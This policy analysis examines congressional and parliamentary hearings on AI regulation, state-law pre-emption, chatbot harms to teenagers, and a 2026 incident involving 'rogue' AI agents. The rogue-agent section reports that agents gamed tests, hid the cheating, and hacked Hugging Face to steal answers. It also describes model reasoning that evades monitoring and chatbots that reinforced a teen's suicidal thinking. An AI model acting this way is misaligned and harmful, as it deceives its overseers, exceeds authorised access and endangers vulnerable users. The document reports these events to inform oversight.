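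These arguments are much stronger for a national standard than for a freeze with nothing in its place. Heather made a fair point that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI separately, but the EU had passed its own law. Bhargava wanted federal rules to replace the patchwork of state laws, and warned that having no guardrails at all could cause "real societal harm". He didn't endorse the freeze in his spoken testimony, but Obernolte described him as supportive "with some caveats", treating his support for federal regulation as support for pausing state laws without it.

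Obernolte's better argument for acting first was that states defend their own rules once they have them, which he said had made a national privacy law impossible. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, blamed Republican leaders for that failure, saying they had given in to technology companies. She said blocking state laws would give Congress another reason to delay. Both explanations may be partly true, and nobody at the hearing offered evidence to show which mattered more.

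Cruz and Thierer cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as a precedent. Cruz called it a ten-year moratorium, but it was originally set for three years, and Congress then kept extending it. It also covered only certain taxes, so states could still protect internet users from fraud.

Obernolte replied that states could still enforce general laws under the freeze, such as those against deceptive business practices, as long as the laws didn't single out AI. That answers the charge that consumers would have had no protection, but not Kak's point that suing under general laws is slow and happens after the harm. The freeze could have blocked a law requiring insurers to say when software has denied a claim, because such a law has to mention software. State officials from both parties wanted to keep such laws, and 40 attorneys general wrote to Congress on 16 May to oppose the freeze.

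### Why the Senate voted 99–1

Republicans had put the freeze in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. But every provision in such a bill must affect federal spending or revenue, so Cruz rewrote the freeze as a condition on federal broadband grants, from a programme that Poynter (2025) put at $42 billion. This gave rural states a new reason to object, because they could lose money for internet connections if they kept their AI laws.

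Because Democrats opposed the freeze, Cruz could lose only three Republican votes. Josh Hawley already opposed it, and 17 Republican governors asked Congress to drop it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's 2024 law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year freeze with exceptions for such laws and for child safety. She abandoned the deal a day later, saying it would still let big technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives.

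Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the freeze. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it. The margin exaggerates the opposition to the freeze, because Cruz and other supporters of the freeze joined the majority once they knew they had lost. Two days earlier, the five-year version had seemed likely to pass.

Opponents of the freeze won mainly because it threatened laws that Republican states had already passed. Neither hearing explains the result. Kak made many of the same arguments as Blackburn, but the attorneys general had sent their letter before Kak testified, and Blackburn had her own state's law to defend.

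### Pre-emption after the vote

Later in 2025, Republican leaders considered adding pre-emption to the annual defence bill but dropped the idea. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase a state law, and has contested every federal attempt since then (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The dispute over Colorado's law reached the courts (Addicting Info, *Who gets to regulate AI?*, 2026).

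In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan, who had argued on opposite sides of the House hearing, published a joint draft called the Great American AI Act. It would block state laws for three years instead of ten. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) described these as laws on AI development. In return, the leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, would be audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

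The draft addressed the Democrats' main objection from 2025, that Republicans wanted to remove state rules before writing federal ones, and it was closer to the task force's advice about precise scope. But the testimony is a weak explanation for the change. Obernolte had already said at the hearing that nobody wanted the freeze to last ten years, and Trahan had said that a patchwork of state laws was bad for consumers as well as business. The two may have been closer to agreement than their speeches suggested.

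Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Unions and consumer groups also opposed it. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any general law overriding state AI laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Athena Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' gains in the November elections, but thought the new Congress might agree on a federal standard.

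## The US Senate hearing on chatbots and children, September 2025

On 16 September 2025, three parents told the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism what chatbots had written to their sons. Senator Josh Hawley chaired the hearing, and Senator Marsha Blackburn was among the seven senators who heard the parents. Eleven weeks earlier, Blackburn had given up on the federal freeze of state AI laws, partly because she thought it would let technology companies exploit children.

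Two of the parents had lost a son to suicide. Megan Garcia's son Sewell, 14, had spent months talking to invented characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. Matthew Raine's son Adam, 16, had used ChatGPT, at first for homework. A mother from Texas, who testified as Jane Doe, said Character.AI's chatbots had turned her teenage son against his family and encouraged him to harm himself. He was living in a residential treatment centre. The other witnesses were Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates children's media and campaigns for stricter rules, and Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association (APA).

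According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), Hawley said he had invited the companies and had directly asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to come or send someone. None of them came, and they don't seem to have given a public reason. Hawley said they wanted to avoid accountability. Character.AI and OpenAI were also defending lawsuits by these families, which gave them a reason not to testify under oath. Sam Altman did publish a statement on teenagers' safety that morning, which Hawley held up and dismissed. Two days later Hawley demanded documents from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, according to his office's announcement, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

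### What three families' accounts can show

Private citizens made up under 3% of the congressional witnesses that Ban and colleagues counted, but three of the five at this hearing. These three had read their sons' conversations with chatbots, which gave them evidence that the experts lacked. Raine testified that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had. When Adam wrote that he wanted his family to notice and stop him, the chatbot discouraged him from letting them.

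A record like this is strong evidence that a product can fail badly and keep failing for months. It can also reveal a danger that nobody is measuring. Garcia said doctors did not know about companion chatbots, which act as a friend, partner or confidant. Doe said a psychologist had not taken her concern seriously because her son had been talking to a machine.

The parents' accounts are weaker evidence that chatbots caused the harm. Raine believed his son would be alive if ChatGPT had answered differently. He may well be right, but nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. In November 2025 OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had not caused the death. It said that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Raine acknowledged some of these referrals in his written statement, as Senator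 Amy Klobuchar pointed out. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still make things worse in the next message. OpenAI was absent from the hearing, so the senators could not test either account. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits, including Garcia's, so no jury decided the question in her case.

Individual cases also can't show how common the harm is. Most American teenagers have used a chatbot, so many of those who die by suicide will have used one even if chatbots have no effect on the risk. Torney may be right that the known deaths are "the tip of the iceberg", but these three cases don't show it.

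Senators restated even well-established facts imprecisely, as when two of them described a limit on liability as an offer of payment. Doe testified that Character.AI had invoked a contract capping its liability at $100. Hawley asked whether the company had "offered you 100 bucks", and she agreed. Blackburn later repeated that it had offered her $100.

### What product tests can show

Common Sense Media had worked with a Stanford University laboratory to test chatbots, using accounts that posed as teenagers. The clearest result in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025) concerns Meta AI, the assistant in Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. When testers' messages clearly mentioned suicide or self-harm, Meta AI responded appropriately in only about one conversation in five. Torney added that *The Washington Post* had confirmed many of the results, and that testers were still getting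 harmful answers the night before the hearing.

Tests have an advantage over cases because the tester controls what the "child" writes, and anyone with an account can repeat the test after a company says it has fixed the problem. Tests can show that a product responds badly to certain messages, and how often, but not how often real teenagers send such messages or whether the replies change what they do. Torney's statement also didn't say how many conversations the one-in-five figure came from. Without outside tests, Congress would have to rely on the companies' own. In his written answers after the hearing, *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney* (2025), Torney told Senator Chris Coons that platforms' terms of service created legal uncertainty for this kind of outside testing.

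### What population research can show

Only research on large groups can show how many children use chatbots and whether those children fare worse than others. Researchers also need to follow the same children over time or run an experiment to tell whether chatbots are the cause, since teenagers may turn to chatbots because they are already lonely.

Prinstein (2025), in *Written Testimony of Mitchell J. Prinstein*, acknowledged that little of this research existed. He warned that some of his sources were preprints or preliminary data, and said he had seen no epidemiological data on how many people used chatbots as therapists. Studies of adolescents at a single point in time linked using AI for companionship with loneliness and worse mental health. Some research on adults suggested that AI companions reduced loneliness in the short term, while other research suggested they increased it over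 time.

Torney's written statement, by contrast, called the claim that companions reduce loneliness "false and dangerous". Its footnote for the companies' claim cited a Harvard Business School working paper, *AI companions reduce loneliness*. The two expert witnesses disagreed on this point, and no senator asked about it.

At Blumenthal's hearings senators usually dropped the hedges from scientific claims, but here the scientist, Prinstein, dropped his own when he spoke. His written statement said that "emerging research suggests" children are more likely to trust information from AI than from their parents and teachers. At the hearing he said, "Science reveals that many youths now are more likely to trust AI". The footnote in his written statement cited a study of social media and mental health and a guide to early childhood, neither of which is an obvious source for the claim.

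Torney's survey figures changed too. His written statement reported that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion and that over half used them regularly. When he spoke, he said three in four teenagers were "already using" them and added that only 37% of parents knew their children were using AI. The 37% came from a different survey, about AI in general. Senator Katie Britt later repeated both figures.

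Research published soon after the hearing gives a better idea of how widely young people use chatbots. The Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* found that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used chatbots and about three in ten did so daily. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain et al., 2025) surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21. About 13% had sought mental health advice from AI when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and 93% of those had found it at least somewhat helpful. Users can find bad advice helpful, so the 93% figure doesn't show that the advice was good.

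OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people of all ages, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Both sides could cite this figure, because unsafe replies to that many people could do a great deal of harm, and so could cutting them off.

None of these studies measured whether chatbots make young people more likely to harm themselves. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats in November 2025, so researchers could compare the same teenagers before and after the change.

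### The GUARD Act

Four weeks after the hearing, Hawley was circulating a draft bill to ban AI companions for minors (Axios, *Hawley circulating draft AI chatbot bill*, 2025). He introduced it on 28 October as the GUARD Act, with parents at the press conference. Of the seven senators who had attended the hearing, all but Klobuchar sponsored it. The Judiciary Committee approved an amended version unanimously on 30 April 2026.

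Both versions are in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026). The table compares the amended version with the evidence from the hearing.

| Provision | Parents' accounts | Tests or research |
|---|---|---|
| Fines of up to $250,000 if a company knowingly or recklessly offers a chatbot that induces minors to harm themselves | All three families | Common Sense Media's tests |
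| The same for sexual content | Garcia and Doe | Common Sense Media's tests |
| Chatbots must disclose that they are not human and may not claim to be licensed professionals | Garcia | Examples from Torney and Prinstein |
| Age verification for AI companions | Age ratings and parental controls had failed; Garcia asked for verification | Evidence that children get past existing limits, but none that verification works |
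| Ban on companions for minors | Garcia wanted under-18s kept off chatbots; Raine doubted that they needed AI companions | Tests showed serious failures, but nobody had studied a ban |
| Notices that chatbots don't provide financial services | None | None |
| Repeated age checks for existing users | None | None |

The bill's findings cite no figures or studies. They say that companions "can" manipulate emotions. Hawley later made a less cautious claim, that chatbots "are killing our kids", in his office's *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*.

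Age verification is a plausible answer to Doe's complaint that Character.AI's 12-plus age rating had misled her. But the witnesses gave no error rates or costs for it, and did not say how easily a determined teenager could get round a check. Prinstein cited an unpublished study in which 10 to 20% of children under 13 used generative AI despite the platforms' age limits. This shows that the current limits are inadequate, but not that verification would work better.

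The ban has more support from the testimony, but mostly from Torney and Garcia. The APA asked for safe default settings, independent testing and long-term research, not a ban. Torney's organisation had been calling for a ban since April 2025. It had also sponsored a California bill to restrict children's access to companions, which the legislature passed and Newsom vetoed in October. This earlier campaign explains the ban at least as well as the testimony does, so the ban fails the test for influence. The parents probably did more to make the ban urgent and hard to oppose. Durbin said that hearing families' stories had brought a distant issue "close to home". An experiment discussed later tests whether stories move lawmakers more than expert information does.

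Four of the five witnesses wanted companies to test chatbots for safety before children could use them, but the bill doesn't require this. The committee also cut back two provisions that matched the testimony. Prinstein had asked for frequent reminders that a chatbot is not human. The original bill required one every 30 minutes, but the amended version requires one only at the start of a conversation. Raine had said he wouldn't want a chatbot to speak to a 20-year-old the way one spoke to his son. The original offence covered encouraging anyone to commit suicide, but the amended one covers only encouraging minors to do so.

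### Privacy, support and free speech

Nobody at the hearing opposed age checks or a ban. Speakers raised privacy only to complain about the data that chatbot companies collect, and free speech only to reject it as a defence. Garcia said that a court had so far refused to accept that defence in her case, Blumenthal said that a service sold for profit had no such privilege, and Prinstein said that the problem was the products' design, not their content. Hawley added only a survey and statements by two campaigners to the record. The committee later heard plenty of criticism from outside, but these witnesses could not have informed senators about the possible drawbacks of a ban.

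The digital rights group EFF objected that the bill would make companies collect sensitive identity data and would discourage people from speaking freely online. It also pointed out that a teenager could not appeal a mistaken age estimate and parents could not give permission. Civil liberties groups told The Record that broad wording could stop children from using chatbots for homework.

According to ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), Hawley replies that the bill bans children only from companions, not from chatbots in general. ITIF, a think tank that usually favours light regulation of technology, answers that companions can serve minors as tutors, coaches or therapists.

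The amendment makes Hawley's distinction harder to draw. The original bill defined companions by what their makers designed them to do. Under the new definition, a chatbot can also count if it simulates an emotional interaction in which the user makes "emotional disclosures". ChatGPT might therefore count as a companion whenever a teenager confides in it. That would cover Adam Raine's conversations, which a ban on dedicated companion apps would have missed, but also those of a teenager who has nobody else to talk to. In a written statement, Torney dismissed the idea that refusing such conversations could do harm as "false and cynical", without citing any research. The evidence doesn't show whether more teenagers are in Raine's position or have nobody else to talk to.

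The sponsors have a better answer on privacy. The amended bill requires age checks only for companion chatbots, where the original required them for all chatbots, and lets companies use age information from a phone's operating system or an app store. Companies may collect only the data they need and may not sell it. Many adults would still have to prove their age to use a legal product. On free speech, the bill calls protecting children a "compelling governmental interest", a phrase that courts use when deciding whether a restriction on speech is constitutional. The committee also added a clause to preserve the rest of the law if a court struck down part of it, presumably because it expected a legal challenge.

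### Where the bill stood in late 2026

The GUARD Act was still awaiting a full Senate vote at the end of June 2026, and there is no sign that it has become law since. Other senators proposed less drastic rules. The Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) described a June bill that emphasised parents' control, and News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reported a July bill that would require parental safeguards and forbid romantic conversations with children.

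The House passed its own package on children's online safety in late June (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four rival proposals, some of them on chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). State legislators had by then introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). The companies that had stayed away from Hawley's hearing were involved in that work. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to get some of their main products exempted.

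A separate bill addressed Doe's request for a day in court. On 16 November 2026, Hawley and Durbin proposed to stop companies from forcing cases of online harm to minors into private arbitration, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). Doe's testimony is only one likely reason for the bill, which came the day before a hearing on the gaming platform Roblox, where families had the same complaint.

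## The US Senate hearing on rogue AI agents, September 2026

A year after hearing from the three parents, Hawley chaired another Senate hearing on AI, this time as head of the Homeland Security Committee's subcommittee on disaster management. The hearing was about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers store and share code.

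The Senate Homeland Security Committee's official notice, *Rogue AI* (2026), gives the hearing date as 30 September. Five witnesses testified. Chris Painter, who had told California's Assembly in 2024 what safety tests cost, was now president of METR. Marius Hobbhahn ran Apollo Research, which, like METR, tests AI models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit. Paul Ohm was a law professor at Georgetown University, and Kurt Gaudette was a senior vice-president at Dragos, which protects industrial systems from hackers.

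Hawley said that Sam Altman had declined to appear. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing, and that it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Members of Congress were therefore hearing from OpenAI in private, without anyone present who could contradict it.

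### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports Painter's testimony that the company launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. The agents had also found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide it.

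OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the tests, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI discovered that its models were responsible at least a week after the first sign of trouble, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during similar tests.

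### What the investigators could see

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes the eight days before OpenAI's public disclosure.

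Wijk and colleagues wrote that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Solender and Curi (2026) noted in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* that Hawley's complaint about missing details concerned a different document, OpenAI's own report. Richard Blumenthal said in a letter published by his office (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026) that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing. But Platformer pointed out that no law required OpenAI to make this much public. The senators had unusually good evidence because the company under investigation had chosen to give outsiders access.

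Kokotajlo told the senators that there had been several "rogue swarms" and that METR could investigate only one. He compared this to investigating a worker's death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. The day before, Toh (2026) had urged the government in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* to look at systemic failures, which a single incident can't reveal.

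A more important limit for Hawley was that Wijk and colleagues studied only how the agents behaved. He wanted to know whether OpenAI had been reckless, which depends on what its staff knew and when. According to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026), he had asked for internal communications in early September, but the deadline was 1 October, the day after the hearing.

### Findings, forecasts and advice

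| Claim | Witness | Support |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 agents launched, 700 involved in the attack | Painter | An outside investigation at OpenAI's offices |
| AI makes attacks on industrial systems faster and easier but is not necessarily inventing new kinds | Gaudette | Cases, including a failed attack on a Mexican water utility |
| People can no longer fully read some models' reasoning | Hobbhahn | Research on one OpenAI model in 2025 |
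| Another swarm seriously compromised OpenAI's own systems | Kokotajlo | Not part of METR's investigation |
| Companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years | Hobbhahn | His judgement |
| About a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 | Kokotajlo | His judgement |
| Developers should pay for some harms even if they were careful | Ohm | Legal argument |

Painter's figures have the best support, but they were already becoming less exact. In his spoken testimony, which he published in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that the swarm that attacked Hugging Face was "about a thousand strong", which is between the number on the message board and the number in the attack.

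Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret, and Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months." His evidence was that one model's reasoning was not entirely in English and that researchers could not understand all of it. That is a problem for anyone who relies on reading a model's reasoning to catch it misbehaving, but it is some way short of agents talking to each other in a code that nobody can follow, and Wijk and colleagues had just managed to study how the Hugging Face agents reasoned and worked together.

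Kokotajlo said his forecast was a personal guess. He gave a 50% chance that AI could do the whole process of AI research, not only the coding, by the end of 2028, and an equal chance that it would take longer. Six weeks later, his group published much shorter forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026). All the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is sensible, but such a large change in six weeks suggests that senators should not have planned around the exact date.

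His other predictions were conditional. He said that if companies automate their research, they will have swarms hundreds of times larger than the one in July. LaCasse omits this condition in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, writing that AI-written code "will eventually produce" those swarms. Hawley, by contrast, was more cautious at the hearing than in his September letter. The letter had cited researchers who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. At the hearing, he said he was unsure that AI would go as far as extinction and spent his time on hacking.

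### Whether China would pause

Several senators worried that new rules would help China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could hurt the United States if China did not accept similar limits. Joni Ernst, a Republican, predicted that it would not. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said. But Gallego found it hard to believe that the Chinese government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its economy.

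Ernst and Gallego could both be right, because China could push AI development as fast as possible and still control how people use it. But Gallego's argument has a gap, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments for many public services but exempt systems that a company develops without offering them to the public. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, so strict control of public products would not have prevented a similar escape from a Chinese laboratory.

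None of the five witnesses was a specialist on Chinese AI policy. Painter is also an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, according to its *The White House's Secret AI Rules* (2026), but he appeared there to discuss how to control AI models. Dragos tracks hacking groups, including Chinese ones, which would help Gaudette describe Chinese attacks on water utilities but not predict how Beijing would respond if Washington slowed AI down. In reply to Ernst, Kokotajlo thought that making American companies spend less on improving their models could also slow China's progress, presumably because Chinese developers learn from American models. He too was speaking outside his field.

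The argument about how China would respond also mattered less than the time spent on it suggests. Ohm, Painter and Hobbhahn asked for liability, disclosure and outside evaluation, none of which requires a pause. A company that has to report a break-in within days, for example, loses very little to a Chinese rival. China's response matters mainly for Kokotajlo's proposal to cut the computing power companies use for AI research.

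### Who was missing

Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Hugging Face testified. An OpenAI engineer could have explained which safeguards failed and might have disputed Kokotajlo's account of the other swarms. In ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had investigated extensively, published a detailed report and was strengthening its practices. In June, before the break-in, a House subcommittee had heard from Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *The AI Security Landscape*. A legal advocacy group sued OpenAI over Hugging Face the day before Hawley's hearing, which gave Altman the same reason to stay away that the chatbot companies had in 2025.

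The panel also included no one who doubted the more extreme dangers. ITIF's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) discussed how a godlike AI could "hypothetically" cause existential harm. A sceptic of that kind might have argued that how agents behave in a hacking test is a poor guide to how they behave in office work, and that AI that writes code may still be bad at deciding what to research. Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo could probably have answered both points, but no one pressed them to.

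A critic of strict liability would have had a stronger case. Strict liability makes a careful company pay as much as a careless one for the same harm, and it is especially hard on developers of open models, who can't control what others do with them. It could also make companies less willing to disclose their failures voluntarily, and Congress learned most of what it knew about Hugging Face through voluntary disclosure. Ohm himself made part of the opposing case by praising the common law as flexible enough to handle new situations, but he still wanted new laws because he expected years of confusing court decisions without them.

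Gaudette came closest to offering a different approach. The attack on the Mexican utility failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. He said many small American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks. He wanted better sharing of information about threats and a clearer federal contact during attacks. Better defences would help against all hackers, whatever Congress decides about AI companies.

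### Three standards of liability

Hawley summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it", which describes strict liability. The bill he had announced the day before set a lower standard for companies. According to Roll Call, it would make developers liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, and would clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to them. Proving recklessness generally means showing that a company knew of a serious risk and ignored it, which is difficult without the kind of documents Hawley was still waiting for.

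Ohm did want strict liability, but only when an agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face break-in, which led to the hearing, doesn't seem to have caused any of these, so his rule would not have covered it. For cyberattacks more generally, he suggested letting people sue AI developers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The act already lets some victims sue hackers, but it rules out suits over negligently designed software. Much of the act also depends on intent, and in August Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) had asked in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company could be liable under it at all when the hacker is an autonomous agent.

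### The ideas were older than the hearing

Hawley had asked Altman in his September letter, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" By the time the witnesses finished, he and Senator Chris Murphy had also announced their liability bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that they had introduced it, but a day later LaCasse still described it as planned. In a written statement for Schumer's forums in 2023, Mackenzie Arnold, a legal researcher, had already recommended strict liability for AI attacks on critical infrastructure.

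Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Painter asked for more public disclosure of incidents and of what frontier models can do. Kokotajlo wanted companies to reveal incident logs and how they divide computing power between safety research and other work. California's SB 53 already required incident reports, though confidential ones, and Representative Nathaniel Moran had introduced a federal reporting bill before the hearing. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, mentions the reporting bill in describing a later bill, by Moran and Ted Lieu, that would let the government shut down rogue models.

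Hobbhahn asked for "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees while a company is developing a model. Such a law would bring work to Apollo and METR, which is a reason to have others check the idea, though few people know more than they do about testing these models. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed compulsory federal testing in 2025. The week after OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Maria Cantwell pressed for federal testing at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, and in September Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models.

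By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Idea at the hearing | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan, revised) |
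|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Not its main tool, which is government approval before release | Not its main tool, and it sets no binding federal safety standards |
| Outside evaluation | Government evaluators inside companies | Evaluations | Evaluations |
| Slower AI research | Government could limit how fast capabilities grow | Approval could delay a release | Government could block a dangerous model |

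The table has no row for the public disclosure Painter wanted, because evaluations inform a regulator and not necessarily the public. The SAFE AI Act draft is the closest to the testimony. Unlike Ohm's, its liability rule would seem to cover Hugging Face. Its evaluators would have roughly the access Hobbhahn described, but they would work for the government, and he wanted independent researchers.

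None of this passes the test for influence, because each idea had appeared in a bill, letter or statement before 30 September. The break-in explains the new interest in these ideas better than the testimony does, and senators had known about it for two months when Painter described it. Kokotajlo's second recommendation would have been easier to trace. He estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic used about half their computing power for AI research and suggested cutting that to, for example, 10%. The SAFE AI Act's limit on capabilities has a similar purpose but works differently, and Kokotajlo said that Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had already agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". The MONITOR Act's approval requirement looks more like the licensing that Altman proposed in 2023 than anything reporters heard from these five witnesses.

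Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, five months before the date for which Kokotajlo gave his 50% estimate. Under his group's November forecast, they would probably start too late to control the change they were meant to control. Only one Republican backed the draft, and most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee were closer to President Trump's position. The day before the hearing, Trump had accepted voluntary commitments from AI companies and called them "morally binding".

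### A roundtable and a private briefing

Members of Congress also consulted experts less formally in 2026. On 16 April a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives, academics and people who used AI at large companies. The conversation covered chatbots and government data, fake pornography, the war with Iran, energy use and how a congressional district could attract AI firms (Office of Rep. Dave Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026), so no subject can have received much time.

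But the roundtable produced the kind of answer that was missing in September. Representative Eli Crane asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of ITIF, said, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He added that the government should seriously fund AI safety research, because people needed to know much more about how the models work. A sceptic like Atkinson and a worried researcher like Hobbhahn would therefore agree on at least one thing Congress could do. Crane found this out by putting one question to a panel that included a sceptic, and the same approach would work just as well in a formal hearing.

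Senator Bernie Sanders planned a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra were to speak for an hour, with nobody from the leading AI companies, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). Hinton and Tegmark had both warned about AI for years, so the panel was narrower than Hawley's panel or Schumer's closed forums.

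Cotra was one of the three investigators, so senators could have questioned someone who had done the work. Hawley's subcommittee, by contrast, relied on Painter to describe his colleagues' findings. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra called the attack a "major warning shot" that might be the last, and told readers that these were her personal views. Without a public record of the briefing, outsiders can't check whether senators would keep such views separate from the investigation's findings.

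Sanders had already decided what he wanted by the week before the briefing, when he announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The speakers might still have persuaded other senators, which was probably why they were invited.

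## Two UK committees calling for an AI law, autumn 2026

On 13 October 2026, two weeks after testifying to Hawley's subcommittee in Washington, Daniel Kokotajlo gave evidence to MPs on a parliamentary committee in London. This time OpenAI sent someone to answer him, as did Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Five weeks later the committee published a report listing ten gaps in the UK's protection against dangerous AI. Another committee had already called for an AI law in September, but mostly because of discrimination and lost privacy.

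The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) in September, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) in November. The human rights committee has six peers and six MPs, and the business committee has 11 MPs.

| | Human rights committee, 14 September | Business committee, 18 November |
|---|---|---|
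| Evidence | Ten oral sessions and over 70 written submissions, in an inquiry that began in July 2025 | A session on 13 October 2026, plus evidence from an earlier inquiry into AI and work |
| Main witnesses | Academics, campaigners, lawyers, technology firms, regulators, the AI minister | Former AI company staff, four AI companies, the AI Security Institute, senior officials |
| Harms stressed | Discrimination, loss of privacy, lack of redress | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI |
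| Regulator | One independent statutory body that sets codes of practice and punishes breaches | Legal powers to inspect models and stop their deployment, which the AI Security Institute lacks |
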